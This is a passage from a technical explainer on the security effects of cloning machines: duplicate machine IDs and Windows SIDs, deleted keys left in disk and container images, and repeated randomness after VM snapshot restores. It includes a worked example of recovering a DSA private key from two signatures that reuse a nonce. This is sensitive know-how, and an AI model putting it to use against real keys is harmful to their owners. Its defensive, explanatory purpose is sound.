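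### Machine IDs

Linux systems that use systemd, the software that starts and manages services, store a machine ID in `/etc/machine-id`. The ID isn't a credential, so knowing it doesn't let anyone log in to the machine or impersonate it over SSH. Two machines with the same ID usually cause problems in software that uses the ID to tell machines apart.

Duplicate machine IDs are easy to miss. All 100 of the Habr author's clones worked, and the monitoring dashboard showed them as separate hosts. The author noticed the duplicates only while writing an inventory script to collect machine IDs, when the first three rows were identical. An inventory keyed on the ID could have listed all 100 as one machine. The author also warns that monitoring agents on cloned machines can overwrite each other's data.

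Duplicate machine IDs can also cause problems with logs and network addresses. Systemd attaches the machine ID to each log entry, so a central log store that sorts by this ID would mix up entries from different clones. Some Linux network software uses the machine ID to derive the identifier it sends when requesting a network address, so two clones may receive the same address. In the lab described on Habr, however, each clone got its own.

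So the operator's own logs might be no better than GitHub's at showing which of the coding agent's three filesystem forks pushed bad code.

The file systems on the 100 clones also shared an ID, although each clone had its own virtual disk. This caused no trouble until the author attached two of the disks to one recovery machine. Agavriloae and Josephs often had the same problem when they attached Amazon images to their search machine, because Linux would not mount a second file system with an ID already in use. They didn't know why it happened so often, but many public images probably descend from the same few originals.

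Machine IDs are easy to reset. The Habr author empties the file before making the image, and systemd writes a new ID when each clone starts. After the author rebuilt the template, all 100 clones had different machine IDs, SSH host keys and WireGuard keys. File system IDs need more care because a machine's boot settings may refer to them. Windows machines have an identifier comparable to the machine ID, which Microsoft's Sysprep tool resets.

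### Why a deleted key may still be on the disk

On many file systems, deleting a file only marks its space as free, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. An image made with a file-level copy includes only the files that currently exist, but a block-level copy takes every block of the disk, including those marked as free, so it can capture deleted data. Balduzzi and colleagues found that three of the four ways to make an Amazon image worked at block level.

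Researchers used an ordinary recovery tool on 1,100 randomly chosen Linux images and recovered deleted files from 98% of them, ranging from six to more than 40,000 files per image. The files included 232 SSH private keys and 293 AWS certificates and access keys. To protect the owners' privacy, the researchers identified files by type without opening them, so they don't know how many of the keys still worked. They also recovered 8,996 files from an official Amazon image.

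First-boot regeneration has the same weakness, because the clone starts with the old key on its disk and only then deletes it. In a message to the OpenSSH developers' mailing list, *ssh host keys on cloned virtual machines* (2023), Mitterer warns that the old key may well remain readable from inside the clone after deletion. This depends on the file system, what the clone has written since, and whether it sends DISCARD commands, which tell the storage which blocks it no longer needs.

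A recovered host key is useful only if some machine still uses it, such as the original server or another clone that never replaced its key. If an operator gives a clone to someone they don't trust, it is therefore safer to change the original's key as well.

Tools such as `shred` overwrite a file before deleting it, but on copy-on-write storage, running one inside a clone leaves the old data in the snapshot. The operator can avoid this by never generating a host key in the image.

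Container images can also preserve deleted files. Docker, the most widely used container software, builds an image from layers. Dahlmanns and colleagues explain that each layer records what changed on the file system after a command. If one command adds a private key and a later one deletes it, the key disappears from the running container but remains in the earlier layer, which is included when anyone downloads the image.

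## Do duplicated Windows security identifiers cause harm?

Cloned Windows machines share a machine security identifier (machine SID), which is comparable to the Linux machine ID. For years administrators replaced duplicate SIDs because they considered them a security risk. In 2009 Mark Russinovich of Microsoft argued that the duplicates were harmless. He was probably right at the time, but since August 2025 Microsoft's updates have stopped clones on recent versions of Windows from logging in to each other.

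### What a machine SID is

Windows gives a security identifier, or SID, to every user, group and computer that can hold permissions. File permissions refer to SIDs rather than names, so renaming an account doesn't affect them. A machine SID has the form S-1-5-21-*a*-*b*-*c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are 32-bit numbers that Windows Setup picks at random. Two separate installations therefore have practically no chance of getting the same three.

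A local account exists on only one machine, and Windows creates its SID by appending a number to the machine SID. The built-in Administrator account always gets 500, and accounts that people create start at 1000. If Alice's and Ben's laptops are clones that share the machine SID S-1-5-21-*a*-*b*-*c*, and each person creates an account numbered 1001, both accounts have the SID S-1-5-21-*a*-*b*-*c*-1001.

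Companies often join their computers to a domain, a group of machines managed through central servers called domain controllers. The domain gives each computer an account with its own password and SID. Clones that join after being copied therefore have different domain accounts, even though their machine SIDs match. If someone clones a computer that has already joined, the clone also gets the original's domain account, and Russinovich agreed that this causes problems.

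### The argument that duplicates are harmless

In 1997, Russinovich wrote NewSID, a free tool that gave a cloned machine a new SID. According to its download page, Microsoft's *NewSID v4.10*, duplicates weakened security on removable disks and in workgroups, which are networks without a domain. Years later, some users reported that Windows components failed after they ran NewSID. While investigating, Russinovich realised he had taken the danger of duplicates on faith. He asked Microsoft's security and deployment teams, and nobody could describe a case where two machines with the same SID would cause trouble. Microsoft retired NewSID on November 3, 2009, and he explained why in Microsoft's *The Machine SID Duplication Myth (and Why Sysprep Matters)*.

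He argues that a duplicate can matter only if one computer uses another's machine SID. Suppose Ben connects to a shared folder on Alice's laptop. If his laptop sent his SID and hers compared it with the folder's permissions, Ben would get Alice's access. But Windows doesn't let Ben log in to her laptop with an account that exists only on his. He has to give the name and password of an account on Alice's laptop, or of one in a domain her laptop trusts.

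Alice's laptop then looks up the account's SID in its own database or gets it from a domain controller, and never uses the machine SID of Ben's laptop. Russinovich adds that knowing a SID can't be enough to get in, because built-in accounts such as Local System have the same SID on every Windows computer.

He allows one exception, which is that an ordinary member of a domain must have a different machine SID from the domain's controllers. This is because the domain takes its SID from the machine SID of its first controller, and every later controller adopts the same one. The exception matters if a company builds its first controller and its other servers from one image.

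The other traditional worry was removable disks. If Alice sets permissions on a file on an external drive so that only her local account can open it, Ben's account on the cloned laptop can open it too, because it has the same SID. Russinovich replies that the permissions gave no real protection anyway, because anyone can plug the drive into a computer whose operating system ignores them, so Alice needs encryption. This seems right to me, though he is conceding that the duplicate SID has an effect.

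Duplicates could still affect software that uses machine SIDs to tell computers apart. Russinovich said that no Microsoft software did this, and that it couldn't work anyway because all of a domain's controllers share a machine SID. Replying to a reader, he agreed that machine SIDs "could have been a constant", apart from their role in domain SIDs.

One reader described a possible counterexample. A customer had many Windows XP computers cloned without new SIDs. When someone gave one of them a name that another already used in the domain, the renamed computer joined without an error and the other began to have login problems. The reader believed that Windows had treated the two as the same computer because their machine SIDs matched. He didn't test this, and the SIDs may not have been the cause, since an administrator can also deliberately attach a new computer to an existing account.

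### Why cloned machines still needed Sysprep

Sysprep is Microsoft's tool for preparing a Windows installation for copying. An administrator runs it before making the image, and each clone then generates its own machine SID and other settings when it first starts. Russinovich still told administrators to use it because it resets other identifiers that do cause trouble when two machines share them.

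His example is Windows Server Update Services (WSUS), which companies use to distribute updates and which gives each computer an ID unrelated to the SID. Michael Murgolo, a Microsoft consultant, gave other examples later that year in Microsoft's *Sysprep, Machine SIDs and Other Myths*, including the service that activates Windows licences and MSDTC, which coordinates database transactions across machines. In Windows 7, 26 components had clean-up code that ran before the copying and 21 had code that ran afterwards.

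Many administrators probably blamed the SID because cloning also copied other identifiers that did cause problems. One commenter on Murgolo's post had rolled out machines with duplicate SIDs, and some kept disappearing from the WSUS list until the company installed a fresh image. WSUS was tracking the machines by its own ID, which the cloning had also duplicated. Other commenters reported that Sysprep sometimes left the WSUS ID or the MSDTC identifier unchanged.

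Murgolo agreed that duplicate SIDs caused few problems by themselves, but he thought Sysprep should keep replacing them. Nobody had reviewed all of the Windows source code and every third-party application, so he called it premature to say that nothing else depended on unique SIDs. He also pointed out that administrators can check for duplicate SIDs as an easy first test for a badly made clone.

Some companies nevertheless built products that create machines with the same SID. Citrix sells virtual desktops and can create many of them from one master image. According to Citrix's *MCS Provisioned VMs Share an Identical Machine SID*, the duplicate SIDs "aren't an issue" in a domain, because each desktop's domain account has its own SID.

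### The 2025 change to Windows logins

The change came with an optional update in August 2025 and a security update, KB5065426, in September. It affects Windows 11 from version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025. In *Hardening administrative actions* (April 2026), Dashmeet Ajmani of Microsoft explained that the company wanted to stop programs from gaining administrator rights without the user's approval, which has little to do with telling clones apart.

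When an administrator starts a program, Windows normally runs it with ordinary rights until the administrator approves more. A malicious program could try to get around this by logging in over the network to the computer it is running on. Windows must therefore detect these logins, known as loopback, so it can keep the restriction in place.

It does this with a machine ID that the calling computer sends with the login. Microsoft's *2.2.5 LSAP_TOKEN_INFO_INTEGRITY* defines the format for Kerberos, the main login protocol in domains. This format contains a 32-byte machine ID and indicates whether the caller has full or restricted rights. NTLM, an older login protocol, also sends a machine ID, which Microsoft's *2.2.2.2 Single_Host_Data* describes as a random number created when the computer starts.

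Windows created a new machine ID at every start, which an attacker could exploit. A Kerberos login uses a ticket, a piece of data that proves who the caller is. If an attacker kept a loopback ticket and restarted the computer, the machine ID in the ticket no longer matched the current one. Windows then failed to recognise the ticket as its own and could grant full administrator rights.

To close the gap, Microsoft made part of the machine ID persist across restarts. The other part still changes at every start, so a comparison can now come out in three main ways:

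| Persistent part | Per-boot part | Usual meaning | What Windows does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The login comes from this computer since its last start | Treats it as loopback |
| Different | Different | The login comes from another computer | Treats it as an ordinary remote login |
| Same | Different | The ticket dates from before a restart, or someone altered it | Refuses the login and records event 6167 |

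Two clones have the same persistent part but different per-boot numbers because they started separately, so they fall in the last row. The check can't distinguish a clone from the same computer before its last restart, so it refuses the login in both cases. Before the update, Windows compared only the per-boot numbers, so logins between clones succeeded.

A full-memory fork might behave differently because it continues without a restart. It would presumably share both parts with the original, so Windows could mistake a login from one to the other for loopback. Microsoft doesn't discuss this case.

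### What administrators saw

The failures were hard to diagnose because Windows often reported that the username or password was wrong when both were correct. *Windows 11 24H2 RDP, SMB, and printer sharing fail after KB5065426* (Bernier, 2025) describes a company with more than 160 cloned workstations that could no longer share files or printers with each other or connect to each other by remote desktop. Remote desktop connections from the company's servers still worked, and removing the update restored the functions that had failed. The workstations had separate domain accounts, but these did not prevent the failures.

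On September 30, an adviser on Microsoft's forum told Bernier that the company was reviewing the problem as a likely fault in the update. Three weeks later, Microsoft (2025) published a support page in which it called the problem a design change.

Commenters on Microsoft's posts reported buying new or refurbished computers that the seller had set up from a single image. One complained that small businesses now had to reinstall machines through no fault of their own.

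### Whether the SID is the machine ID

Microsoft's explanations mix up SIDs and machine IDs. Ajmani writes that Windows now blocks logins between machines with duplicate SIDs, but describes a mechanism that compares machine IDs. The October support page says only that the updates check SIDs. Microsoft's *Strengthening administrator protection and Kerberos authentication* (2025) says that Microsoft introduced a "machine account" SID that stays the same across restarts, and also describes the two-part machine ID. This is confusing because machine SIDs and domain account SIDs already stayed the same.

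The machine SID and the machine ID can't be the same value, because the SID normally stays fixed from installation, while the whole machine ID used to change at every start and part of it still does. An older version of Microsoft's Kerberos specification calls the machine ID a random string. A newer version says that it identifies the calling machine and must not change at startup, which doesn't quite fit Ajmani's account that part of it changes. Neither version mentions a SID.

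The best evidence connecting duplicate SIDs to file-sharing failures is a test that Sidney Duffy reported in *KB5065426 update stops file and print sharing from working* (OBrien, 2025), a thread on Microsoft's forum. Duffy made two identical virtual machines with the same machine SID as a desktop computer. Neither could open the desktop's shared folder. After Duffy changed one virtual machine's SID with SIDCHG, a commercial tool, and restarted it, that machine could connect but the other still could not. The same fix worked on a cloned physical PC.

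Several other people in the same thread fixed the problem with SIDCHG. One suggested creating a new user account instead, but others found that this didn't help. That is expected, because a new local account's SID still begins with the duplicated machine SID.

A few people reported failures on computers with different SIDs. One traced the failure to a file the update had removed, and the update also broke some older file sharing for unrelated reasons, so these reports are weak evidence against Duffy's test.

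The test doesn't show whether Windows calculates the persistent part from the machine SID or stores a separate value that SIDCHG changes at the same time. The first seems more likely to me, given how Microsoft describes the change, but Microsoft hasn't explained how Windows produces that part. The difference hardly matters to an administrator, who can expect the failure when SIDs are duplicated in either case.

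### Rebuilding the clones

Microsoft's lasting fix is to rebuild every affected machine, using Sysprep when making the image. Ajmani says removing an existing clone from its domain and running Sysprep on it isn't enough. When one user in the forum thread tried it on a deployed computer, the computer wouldn't start and the user's profile was gone.

SIDCHG is quicker, but Microsoft doesn't support it. Russinovich explained in 2009 that such tools may miss some of the places where Windows has stored the old SID. Windows OS Hub's *Fixing Duplicate Security Identifier (SID) Issues in Windows* (2026) advises administrators to decrypt the disk and export saved passwords first, and warns that the computer may have to rejoin its domain.

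Companies that need more time can turn the new check off until the end of 2027. Microsoft first offered a group policy setting for this, then replaced it in spring 2026 with a registry value that it provides only through a support case. The customer must explain why it needs the exception and certify that it can rebuild its clones before the deadline. While the check is off, Windows records event 6168, which warns that an attacker could manipulate a loopback ticket to gain administrator rights.

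Rebuilding doesn't help Citrix's customers in the same way, because every new desktop made from a master image gets the same SID. Citrix's *Windows Update KB5065426 Causes RDP, File Sharing, and Printer Connectivity Issues* recommends using different master images for desktops that need to log in to each other. Citrix says it is working on a way to give each desktop its own SID.

### What is left of the 2009 argument

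Windows OS Hub now calls Russinovich's article the source of a "persistent myth". That seems unfair, because he was describing how Windows worked in 2009, and the 2025 failures come from a check that didn't exist then. Windows may already have been using a machine ID. Microsoft's *6 Appendix A* lists Windows Vista and earlier versions as lacking the Kerberos structure that carries the ID, but it doesn't list Windows 7, which had just come out. However, the ID was random at each start, so clones didn't share it.

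Administrators worried that one user could use a duplicate SID to get another's access, but no one has shown that this fear was justified. Now the duplicate SID keeps that user out even with a valid password. Microsoft says that loopback risks often arise with cloned devices, but the attack it describes reuses a computer's own ticket after a restart and doesn't need a clone.

His conclusion is no longer good advice for current versions of Windows. If Windows calculates the persistent part from the machine SID, his central premise is also now false, because a value based on the caller's SID reaches the other computer and affects the login. If the persistent part is a separate value, the premise may still be literally true, but an administrator who relied on it would have the same broken logins.

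Murgolo's caution has held up better. Russinovich had good grounds for saying that nothing in Windows relied on unique machine SIDs, but he couldn't speak for software that Microsoft hadn't written yet. An update can make a harmless duplicate harmful by making something depend on the SID being unique. This is a reason to reset identifiers before copying, when it is easy, but it doesn't make every duplicate an emergency. If the coding agent's three filesystem forks ran on Windows, they could all still push to GitHub, which doesn't receive the machine SID. Only logins from one fork to another would fail.

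## Why can two copies generate the same random keys?

The cloned servers shared keys generated before the copy was made. Full-memory forks also inherit the state of random number generators, so they can later generate the same new keys.

Suppose the coding agent's operator worries about the shared GitHub token and tells each of the three full-memory forks to create its own SSH key. All three commands succeed, but they may all generate the same key.

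### How a generator stretches its state

A computer collects entropy from events that an attacker can't predict exactly, such as the timing of disk operations and incoming network packets. Programs often need random bytes faster than these events can supply them, so they use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a little entropy into a long stream of output. The generator keeps a secret state *S*. At each request it computes an output and then a new state, using two fixed functions *g* and *f*:

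output*ᵢ* = *g*(*Sᵢ*)

*Sᵢ*₊₁ = *f*(*Sᵢ*)

A pseudorandom number generator computes its output from an internal state. An attacker who doesn't know the state can't feasibly tell the output from true randomness, but the computation is deterministic, so the starting state determines every later output. Two machines restored from the same state therefore produce the same stream until they mix in new entropy. Even then, their outputs diverge only if the new entropy differs between them. The time in whole seconds, for example, may be the same on both.

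In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), Ristenpart and Yilek describe random number generators as a stack. The kernel collects entropy and keeps its own state. A cryptographic library takes a seed from the kernel and keeps a separate state in its program's memory. An application may then take bytes from the library and store them for later. A full-memory snapshot copies both states and any stored bytes, and refreshing the kernel's state afterwards doesn't necessarily refresh the others.

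### Browsers that repeated a secret

Researchers had suggested in 2005 that reusing snapshots could cause security problems, but nobody had reported a case in real software. Ristenpart and Yilek looked for one in web browsers because security experts recommended browsing inside a virtual machine and resetting it to a clean snapshot to remove malware.

In the most common form of TLS at the time, the browser chose a random secret and encrypted it with the website's public key. Both sides then calculated the session keys from this secret and two values that they sent unencrypted. If a browser sent the same secret to two websites, the operator of one could calculate the session keys for the browser's connection to the other and read any traffic they had intercepted from that connection.

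The researchers opened a browser, took a snapshot, restored it and visited one of their servers. They then restored the same snapshot and visited a second server. Both servers recorded the secret they received. Firefox sent the same secret to both servers in all three trials, on Windows XP and on Ubuntu. Enough mouse movement prevented this, because Firefox added new entropy after every 100 mouse events.

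Chrome on Ubuntu also repeated the secret in all three trials, but only if it had visited an encrypted site before the snapshot. On Windows, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari never sent the same secret to two different servers, though they sometimes repeated a secret to the same server.

The current version of TLS no longer lets the browser choose the secret alone, so this exact attack is out of date. Any program that prepares random values in advance can still have the same underlying fault.

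### A web server that repeated its signatures

Ristenpart and Yilek's second target was Apache, then the most widely used web server. Apache seeded OpenSSL's random number generator at startup and added more input before each encrypted connection. By default, this input was only the time in seconds, the process ID and part of the program's stack memory. All three could be the same after two restores of one snapshot.

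The researchers first tried this by hand on a machine that didn't synchronize its clock. One person watched the clock and connected as soon as it reached the next minute. The server repeated its randomness on that attempt and many later ones.

They then wrote a script that tried to connect every tenth of a second, to reach the server as soon as it began answering. For each configuration, they restored the snapshot five times and compared all ten pairs of runs.

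| Virtual machine software | Clock synchronization | Physical host restarted before each run | Pairs with a repeated session ID | Pairs with repeated signing randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | No | No | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| VMware | No | Yes | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | No | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | No | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
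| VMware | Yes | Yes | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Clock synchronization did not reliably prevent the attack, because a restored machine often began answering requests before it had corrected its clock. VirtualBox also took almost the same time to begin answering on every run. In the VMware configuration that produced no repeats, the clock was correct before Apache answered.

The session IDs did little harm by themselves, but the repeated signing randomness let the researchers extract the server's private key.

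### How two signatures reveal a private key

Apache was signing with DSA, the Digital Signature Algorithm. The signer has a private key *d* and turns each message into a number *h* with a hash function. For each signature the signer also picks a secret random number *k*, called a nonce because it must be used only once. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer calculates *r* from *k* and public values, and then

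*s* = (*h* + *dr*) / *k* (mod *n*)

Here *n* is a public prime number. "Mod *n*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, and dividing by *k* means multiplying by the number whose product with *k* is 1 mod *n*.

With one signature, an attacker has one equation and two unknowns, *k* and *d*. Now suppose two forks sign different messages with the same *k*. They also get the same *r*, so anyone comparing the signatures can see the repeat. The two equations are

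*s*₁*k* = *h*₁ + *dr* (mod *n*)

*s*₂*k* = *h*₂ + *dr* (mod *n*)

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key and leaves (*s*₁ − *s*₂)*k* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. The attacker can therefore calculate the nonce, and then use it in the first equation to get the private key:

*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) (mod *n*)

*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *h*₁) / *r* (mod *n*)

In this example, *n* = 101 and *r* = 5. The first message has *h*₁ = 20 and *s*₁ = 5, and the second has *h*₂ = 33 and *s*₂ = 98.

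- *h*₁ − *h*₂ = −13, which is 88 mod 101.
- *s*₁ − *s*₂ = −93, which is 8 mod 101.
- *k* = 88 / 8 = 11.
- *d* = (5 × 11 − 20) / 5 = 35 / 5 = 7.

The second signature confirms the answer, because *s*₂*k* is 98 × 11 = 1078, which leaves a remainder of 68 when divided by 101, and *h*₂ + *dr* is also 33 + 35 = 68.

Real keys use a far larger *n*, about 160 bits long in the version of DSA that Apache used, but a computer can still do the arithmetic almost instantly. The attacker only needs to see the two signatures and know which messages the forks signed, without breaking into either fork. If both forks sign the same message, the signatures are identical and don't reveal the key. Apache was still vulnerable because the client supplies part of what the server signs and can change it for each connection.

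### Signature schemes that avoid the fault

ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA, uses the same equation for *s* and has the same weakness if it picks *k* at random. Ed25519 avoids this weakness by calculating the nonce from the message and a secret that is part of the private key, so two forks that sign different messages get different nonces even if their generators are identical. A deterministic form of ECDSA, standardized in 2013, works similarly. RSA signatures in the common PKCS #1 v1.5 format don't need a nonce.

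Ristenpart and Yilek proposed a more general protection, which they call hedging. Before a cryptographic operation uses a random value *R*, the program runs *R* through a keyed hash together with the operation's other inputs. For a signature, those are the private key and the message. The result is as random as *R* when *R* is good, and it still differs between messages when *R* repeats.

Adding hedging to OpenSSL took fewer than 800 lines of code. The typical time to sign with a 1024-bit DSA key rose by about 8%, from 1,324 to 1,426 microseconds, and there was no clear difference in the time to open a TLS connection.

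Neither approach helps much when the three forks make new SSH keys. Key generation usually has no message or existing private key to mix in, so forks with the same generator state can create the same Ed25519 key. Ristenpart and Yilek suggest that mixing in the name of the key's future owner may sometimes help. This would give the forks different keys, but a fork that still had the copied state and knew another fork's name could calculate that fork's private key, so only new entropy fully solves the problem.

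### The operating system's generator repeated too

Ristenpart and Yilek pointed out that a restore also resets the operating system's random number generator. They didn't know whether the generator would recover in time to provide new entropy if a program asked for random bytes just before using them. In *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014), Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues found that it often didn't.

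Researchers tested `/dev/urandom`, the file Linux programs read random bytes from, on virtual machines running under Xen and VMware. For most tests, they took ten snapshots and restored each one ten times. A program inside the machine detected each restore and began reading 512-bit blocks. Two blocks that long would match only if the generator had been in the same state.

At that time, Linux passed new entropy through a small buffer, then a main pool, and finally the pool that supplied `/dev/urandom`. The kernel moved entropy to the last pool only if it estimated that the main pool held at least 192 bits. After a restore, new entropy could therefore sit in the buffer or main pool while programs read random output generated from the copied state.

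When the researchers drained the main pool before the snapshot, every snapshot produced repeated output for the whole 30-second test. A program without special privileges could keep the pool drained by continuously reading the related file `/dev/random`, and in that test the repeats lasted for all 120 seconds. The problem was much smaller with a full pool. Under Xen, seven of eight snapshots repeated at least one block, for at most 1.7 seconds, and under VMware the researchers saw no repeats.

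Logging in over SSH to prepare the snapshot was typically enough to drain the entropy pool, because each new process used random bytes to protect its own memory.

Everspaugh and colleagues then had OpenSSL generate an RSA key immediately after each restore. An RSA private key contains two secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. They took 27 snapshots with normal settings and restored each twice. In one case, the two keys shared a prime but differed in the other. This breaks both keys, because anyone with the two public keys can find the shared prime as their greatest common divisor:

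gcd(*pq*₁, *pq*₂) = *p*

Most keys differed because OpenSSL also mixed in leftover memory contents. These contents varied because Linux places programs at random memory addresses to make them harder to attack. When the researchers turned that feature off, 23 of 30 snapshots gave two identical private keys. This shows that OpenSSL had been getting different keys largely by accident, though the figure doesn't apply to a normal machine, where the feature is on.

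FreeBSD's random number generator repeated output for up to 100 seconds. On Windows 7, two of the three interfaces tested returned identical sequences after every restore for the full 30 minutes of the test, and the third repeated many of its values. The researchers reported the Windows results to Microsoft.

A filesystem fork is much less likely to generate the same keys as another copy, because it boots again. Everspaugh and colleagues recorded 200 boots on each of four platforms. Linux's first random output was predictable because the kernel generated it before any events had arrived. They estimated that by the second output, an attacker would need at least 2¹²⁹ guesses, which is not feasible.

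The estimated number of guesses was far lower for an attacker who had a copy of a full-memory snapshot, for instance because the operator had shared it as a template. For the tenth output after a restore, about seven milliseconds later, the lower bound was 2²⁷ guesses, or about 134 million. This attack was not carried out. But even if all of an operator's forks produce different keys, that doesn't show that the keys are secret from someone who has the snapshot.

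None of these tests used a hardware random number generator, which many processors now have and which Linux used when available. They also used a version of Linux from before its random number generator was largely rewritten by Jason Donenfeld, who maintains it. So the repeat rates don't apply to a current cloud server, although the copied state is still a problem there.

In *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18*, Donenfeld writes that two machines started from one snapshot will generate the same random numbers unless something intervenes. Firecracker is the open-source program that AWS uses to run the small virtual machines behind Lambda. Its guide *Entropy for Clones* says that on older kernels, timer values and hardware randomness do make the clones' output differ, but that it isn't clear whether the difference is large enough to be secure. The guide advises refreshing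 the random number generator after every restore.

### Three proposed repairs

Software inside a machine can't refresh its random number generators at the right moment unless it can detect that the machine was restored. In 2021, Brooker and colleagues discussed three ways to solve this, including two new Linux interfaces that they proposed.

One proposal, `MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND`, lets a program mark pages of its memory for the kernel to erase when the machine suspends for a snapshot. A library would keep its generator state in those pages. If it read zeros there after the restore, it would get a new seed from the kernel. This also keeps the old state out of the snapshot, so someone who steals the file can't recover it. The original loses its state too, but it can get a new seed in the same way.

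The second approach uses the 128-bit generation identifier, which the host changes after a clone or restore. According to UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, a specification for Linux systems, pausing, rebooting or moving a running machine to another host doesn't change it, because none of these creates a second machine or returns the existing one to an earlier state.

The other new interface, SysGenId, was meant to give ordinary programs this information through a system generation counter, which goes up whenever the machine enters a new generation. A library would store the counter's value next to its generator state and compare it with the current value before producing each output. If the counter had changed, the library would get a new seed first. Because a program can map the counter into its own memory, the check takes little more time than reading one number.

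### What Linux adopted

Mainline Linux, the official version that distributions build on, adopted the generation identifier but not the counter. The kernel developers' messages don't support a 2021 claim by Brooker and colleagues that one of their interfaces had reached mainline. When Donenfeld (2022) proposed his version, he wrote that Amazon's work seemed to have stalled. He called its counter for programs complicated and said he had "something much simpler in mind".

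Seven months later, *#snapsafe* (Chalios, 2022), an AWS conference talk, still presented a generation counter for programs as an experiment. The wipe-on-suspend flag appears not to have been merged either. Linux does have a flag that erases marked pages in the child process after an ordinary `fork()`, but a snapshot of the whole machine doesn't trigger it.

Donenfeld's simpler version became part of Linux kernel 5.18 in 2022. After a restore, Firecracker writes a new generation identifier into the machine's memory and notifies the kernel before the processors start running. The kernel mixes the identifier into its random number generator, which immediately switches to a new state. Without this signal, the generator might continue from the copied state until its next scheduled refresh, usually every five minutes.

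The identifier is random, but the kernel doesn't treat it as secret or count it as entropy. It mainly serves to make the clones' output different. Someone with both the snapshot and the new identifier might be able to calculate the new state, at least until other entropy arrived. AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024), the slides of a later talk, therefore advises against exposing the identifier to programs. Firecracker also offers a virtual device that supplies entropy from the host, which protects against this attack if the kernel reads from it before generating a key.

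### The gap just after a restore

The kernel takes a short time to handle the notification, and programs may run in the meantime. If two forks read random bytes before their kernels have switched state, they can still get the same bytes. This could happen to the coding agent if the snapshot was taken just before it ran the command to create a key.

Linux 6.8 reduced this problem by sending programs a message, called a uevent, once the kernel has refreshed its random number generator. A program can wait for this message before it creates a key. Programs that don't wait can still read from the generator too early, so the protection depends on both the kernel version and whether the software waits.

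| Linux version in the restored machine | What the kernel does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5.18 | Nothing in response to the identifier | Output may repeat until other entropy arrives |
| 5.18 to 6.7 | Refreshes its generator | Programs can read too early and get no message when it is safe |
| 6.8 and later | Refreshes its generator and sends a uevent | Programs that don't wait for the message can read too early |

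These versions are for machines with Intel or AMD processors. Many ARM machines describe their devices to the kernel in a different way, and Linux 6.10 added support for the identifier on those.

Firecracker users may not have had the newer features, because at the end of 2024 the latest Linux version Firecracker supported inside its machines was 6.1. Unless somebody had added the later changes by hand, a machine running 6.1 refreshed its random number generator after a restore but didn't send the message.

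To close the gap completely, operators should add fresh random bytes to the kernel's generator and force it to refresh before any customer code resumes, according to Firecracker's documentation. The sample program there adds the bytes but leaves out the command that forces the refresh, so operators who copy it should add that command.

Brooker and colleagues also point out that a snapshot may be taken after a program generates a random value but before it uses it. A kernel refresh cannot change that value. If the coding agent has already picked a random nonce for a signature, all three forks will use that nonce, however good their generators are afterwards. The program would have to check whether it had been copied and, if so, discard the value.

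### Libraries with their own generators

Refreshing the kernel's random number generator also doesn't refresh the generators that libraries keep in their own memory. OpenSSL takes a seed from the kernel and produces many outputs from it, so after a restore it may continue from the copied state even though the kernel has moved to a new one. According to FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*, the abstract of the 2024 AWS talk, programs outside the kernel, and even other parts of the kernel, still lacked a proper way to adjust.

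Libraries such as OpenSSL can't rely on the uevent. A library runs only when a program calls it, so it would need a separate task to wait for the message. Even then, a program could request a random number after the restore but before the library received the message. The counter that Linux didn't adopt would have suited libraries better, because they could check it on each request.

AWS instead supplies its own patched version of OpenSSL for Lambda MicroVMs. It tells customers whose code uses OpenSSL to start from its base image, which includes the patch, or to install the `openssl-snapsafe-libs` package. It also lists standard random functions in Java, Node.js, Python and .NET that it considers safe, and advises developers to check that their library gets its entropy from `/dev/random` or `/dev/urandom`.

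That advice is a little too loose. It matters whether a library reads from the kernel for every output, and ordinary OpenSSL doesn't, although it also gets its entropy there. Node.js, which is on the list, normally uses OpenSSL for its random bytes, so developers who build their own image should check that it includes the patch. Python's ordinary `random` module isn't on the list. It keeps its state in the program's memory, so two copies will produce the same sequence after a fork. It was never suitable for keys, but an agent's tools may use it to name temporary files or database records.

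Duplicate identifiers can do damage too. Many systems use random identifiers called UUIDs as database keys and request labels, as Brooker (2022) notes in a post about Lambda's snapshot feature. If two forks give different records the same UUID, one record may overwrite the other.

Container forks avoid part of the problem. Copies of a container on one host share the host's kernel, so they get different bytes from `/dev/urandom`. But the fork also copies the process memory that holds a library's random number generator, so the generator may repeat its output in each copy. Nothing triggers a change in a generation identifier, because no virtual machine has been restored.

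### Firecracker's warning

Firecracker's documentation says that, without a strong way to keep unique things unique, "we consider resuming execution from the same state more than once insecure". It gives three examples:

- Machine A stops for good after the snapshot, and only machine B continues from it. Firecracker considers B secure.
- Machine A resumes after the snapshot, and machine B also starts from it. Both are insecure, even if A stops before B starts.
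- Machines B and C both start from the snapshot. Both are insecure, whether or not A continues.

Stopping A doesn't help in the second example because A may already have used random numbers that B will generate again. When an operator rolls an agent back to an earlier snapshot, the agent may also repeat random numbers it used before the rollback, even though only one agent is ever running.

Firecracker kept these examples when it added support for the generation identifier. In *acpi*, the documentation change that describes this support, Chalios says programs can now rely on the kernel for randomness. He warns that everything else, including unique identifiers, stored random numbers and cryptographic tokens, "**will** still be replicated" in every machine that starts from the snapshot. Users have to deal with those themselves.

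Full-memory clones also share Linux's boot ID, a random value created at each startup, because none of them has booted since the snapshot. Programs can't change this ID, so Firecracker's documentation suggests placing another file over the one that contains it if clones need different IDs. It also recommends deleting the file in which Linux saves a random seed for the next boot, so that clones don't all start from the same seed when they restart.

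## What happens when two running copies use the same credential?

A fork with a properly refreshed random number generator can create new keys, but it still has the credentials that existed before the copy. While several copies use the same credential, the service that accepts it cannot reliably treat those copies differently.

### Attribution and revocation

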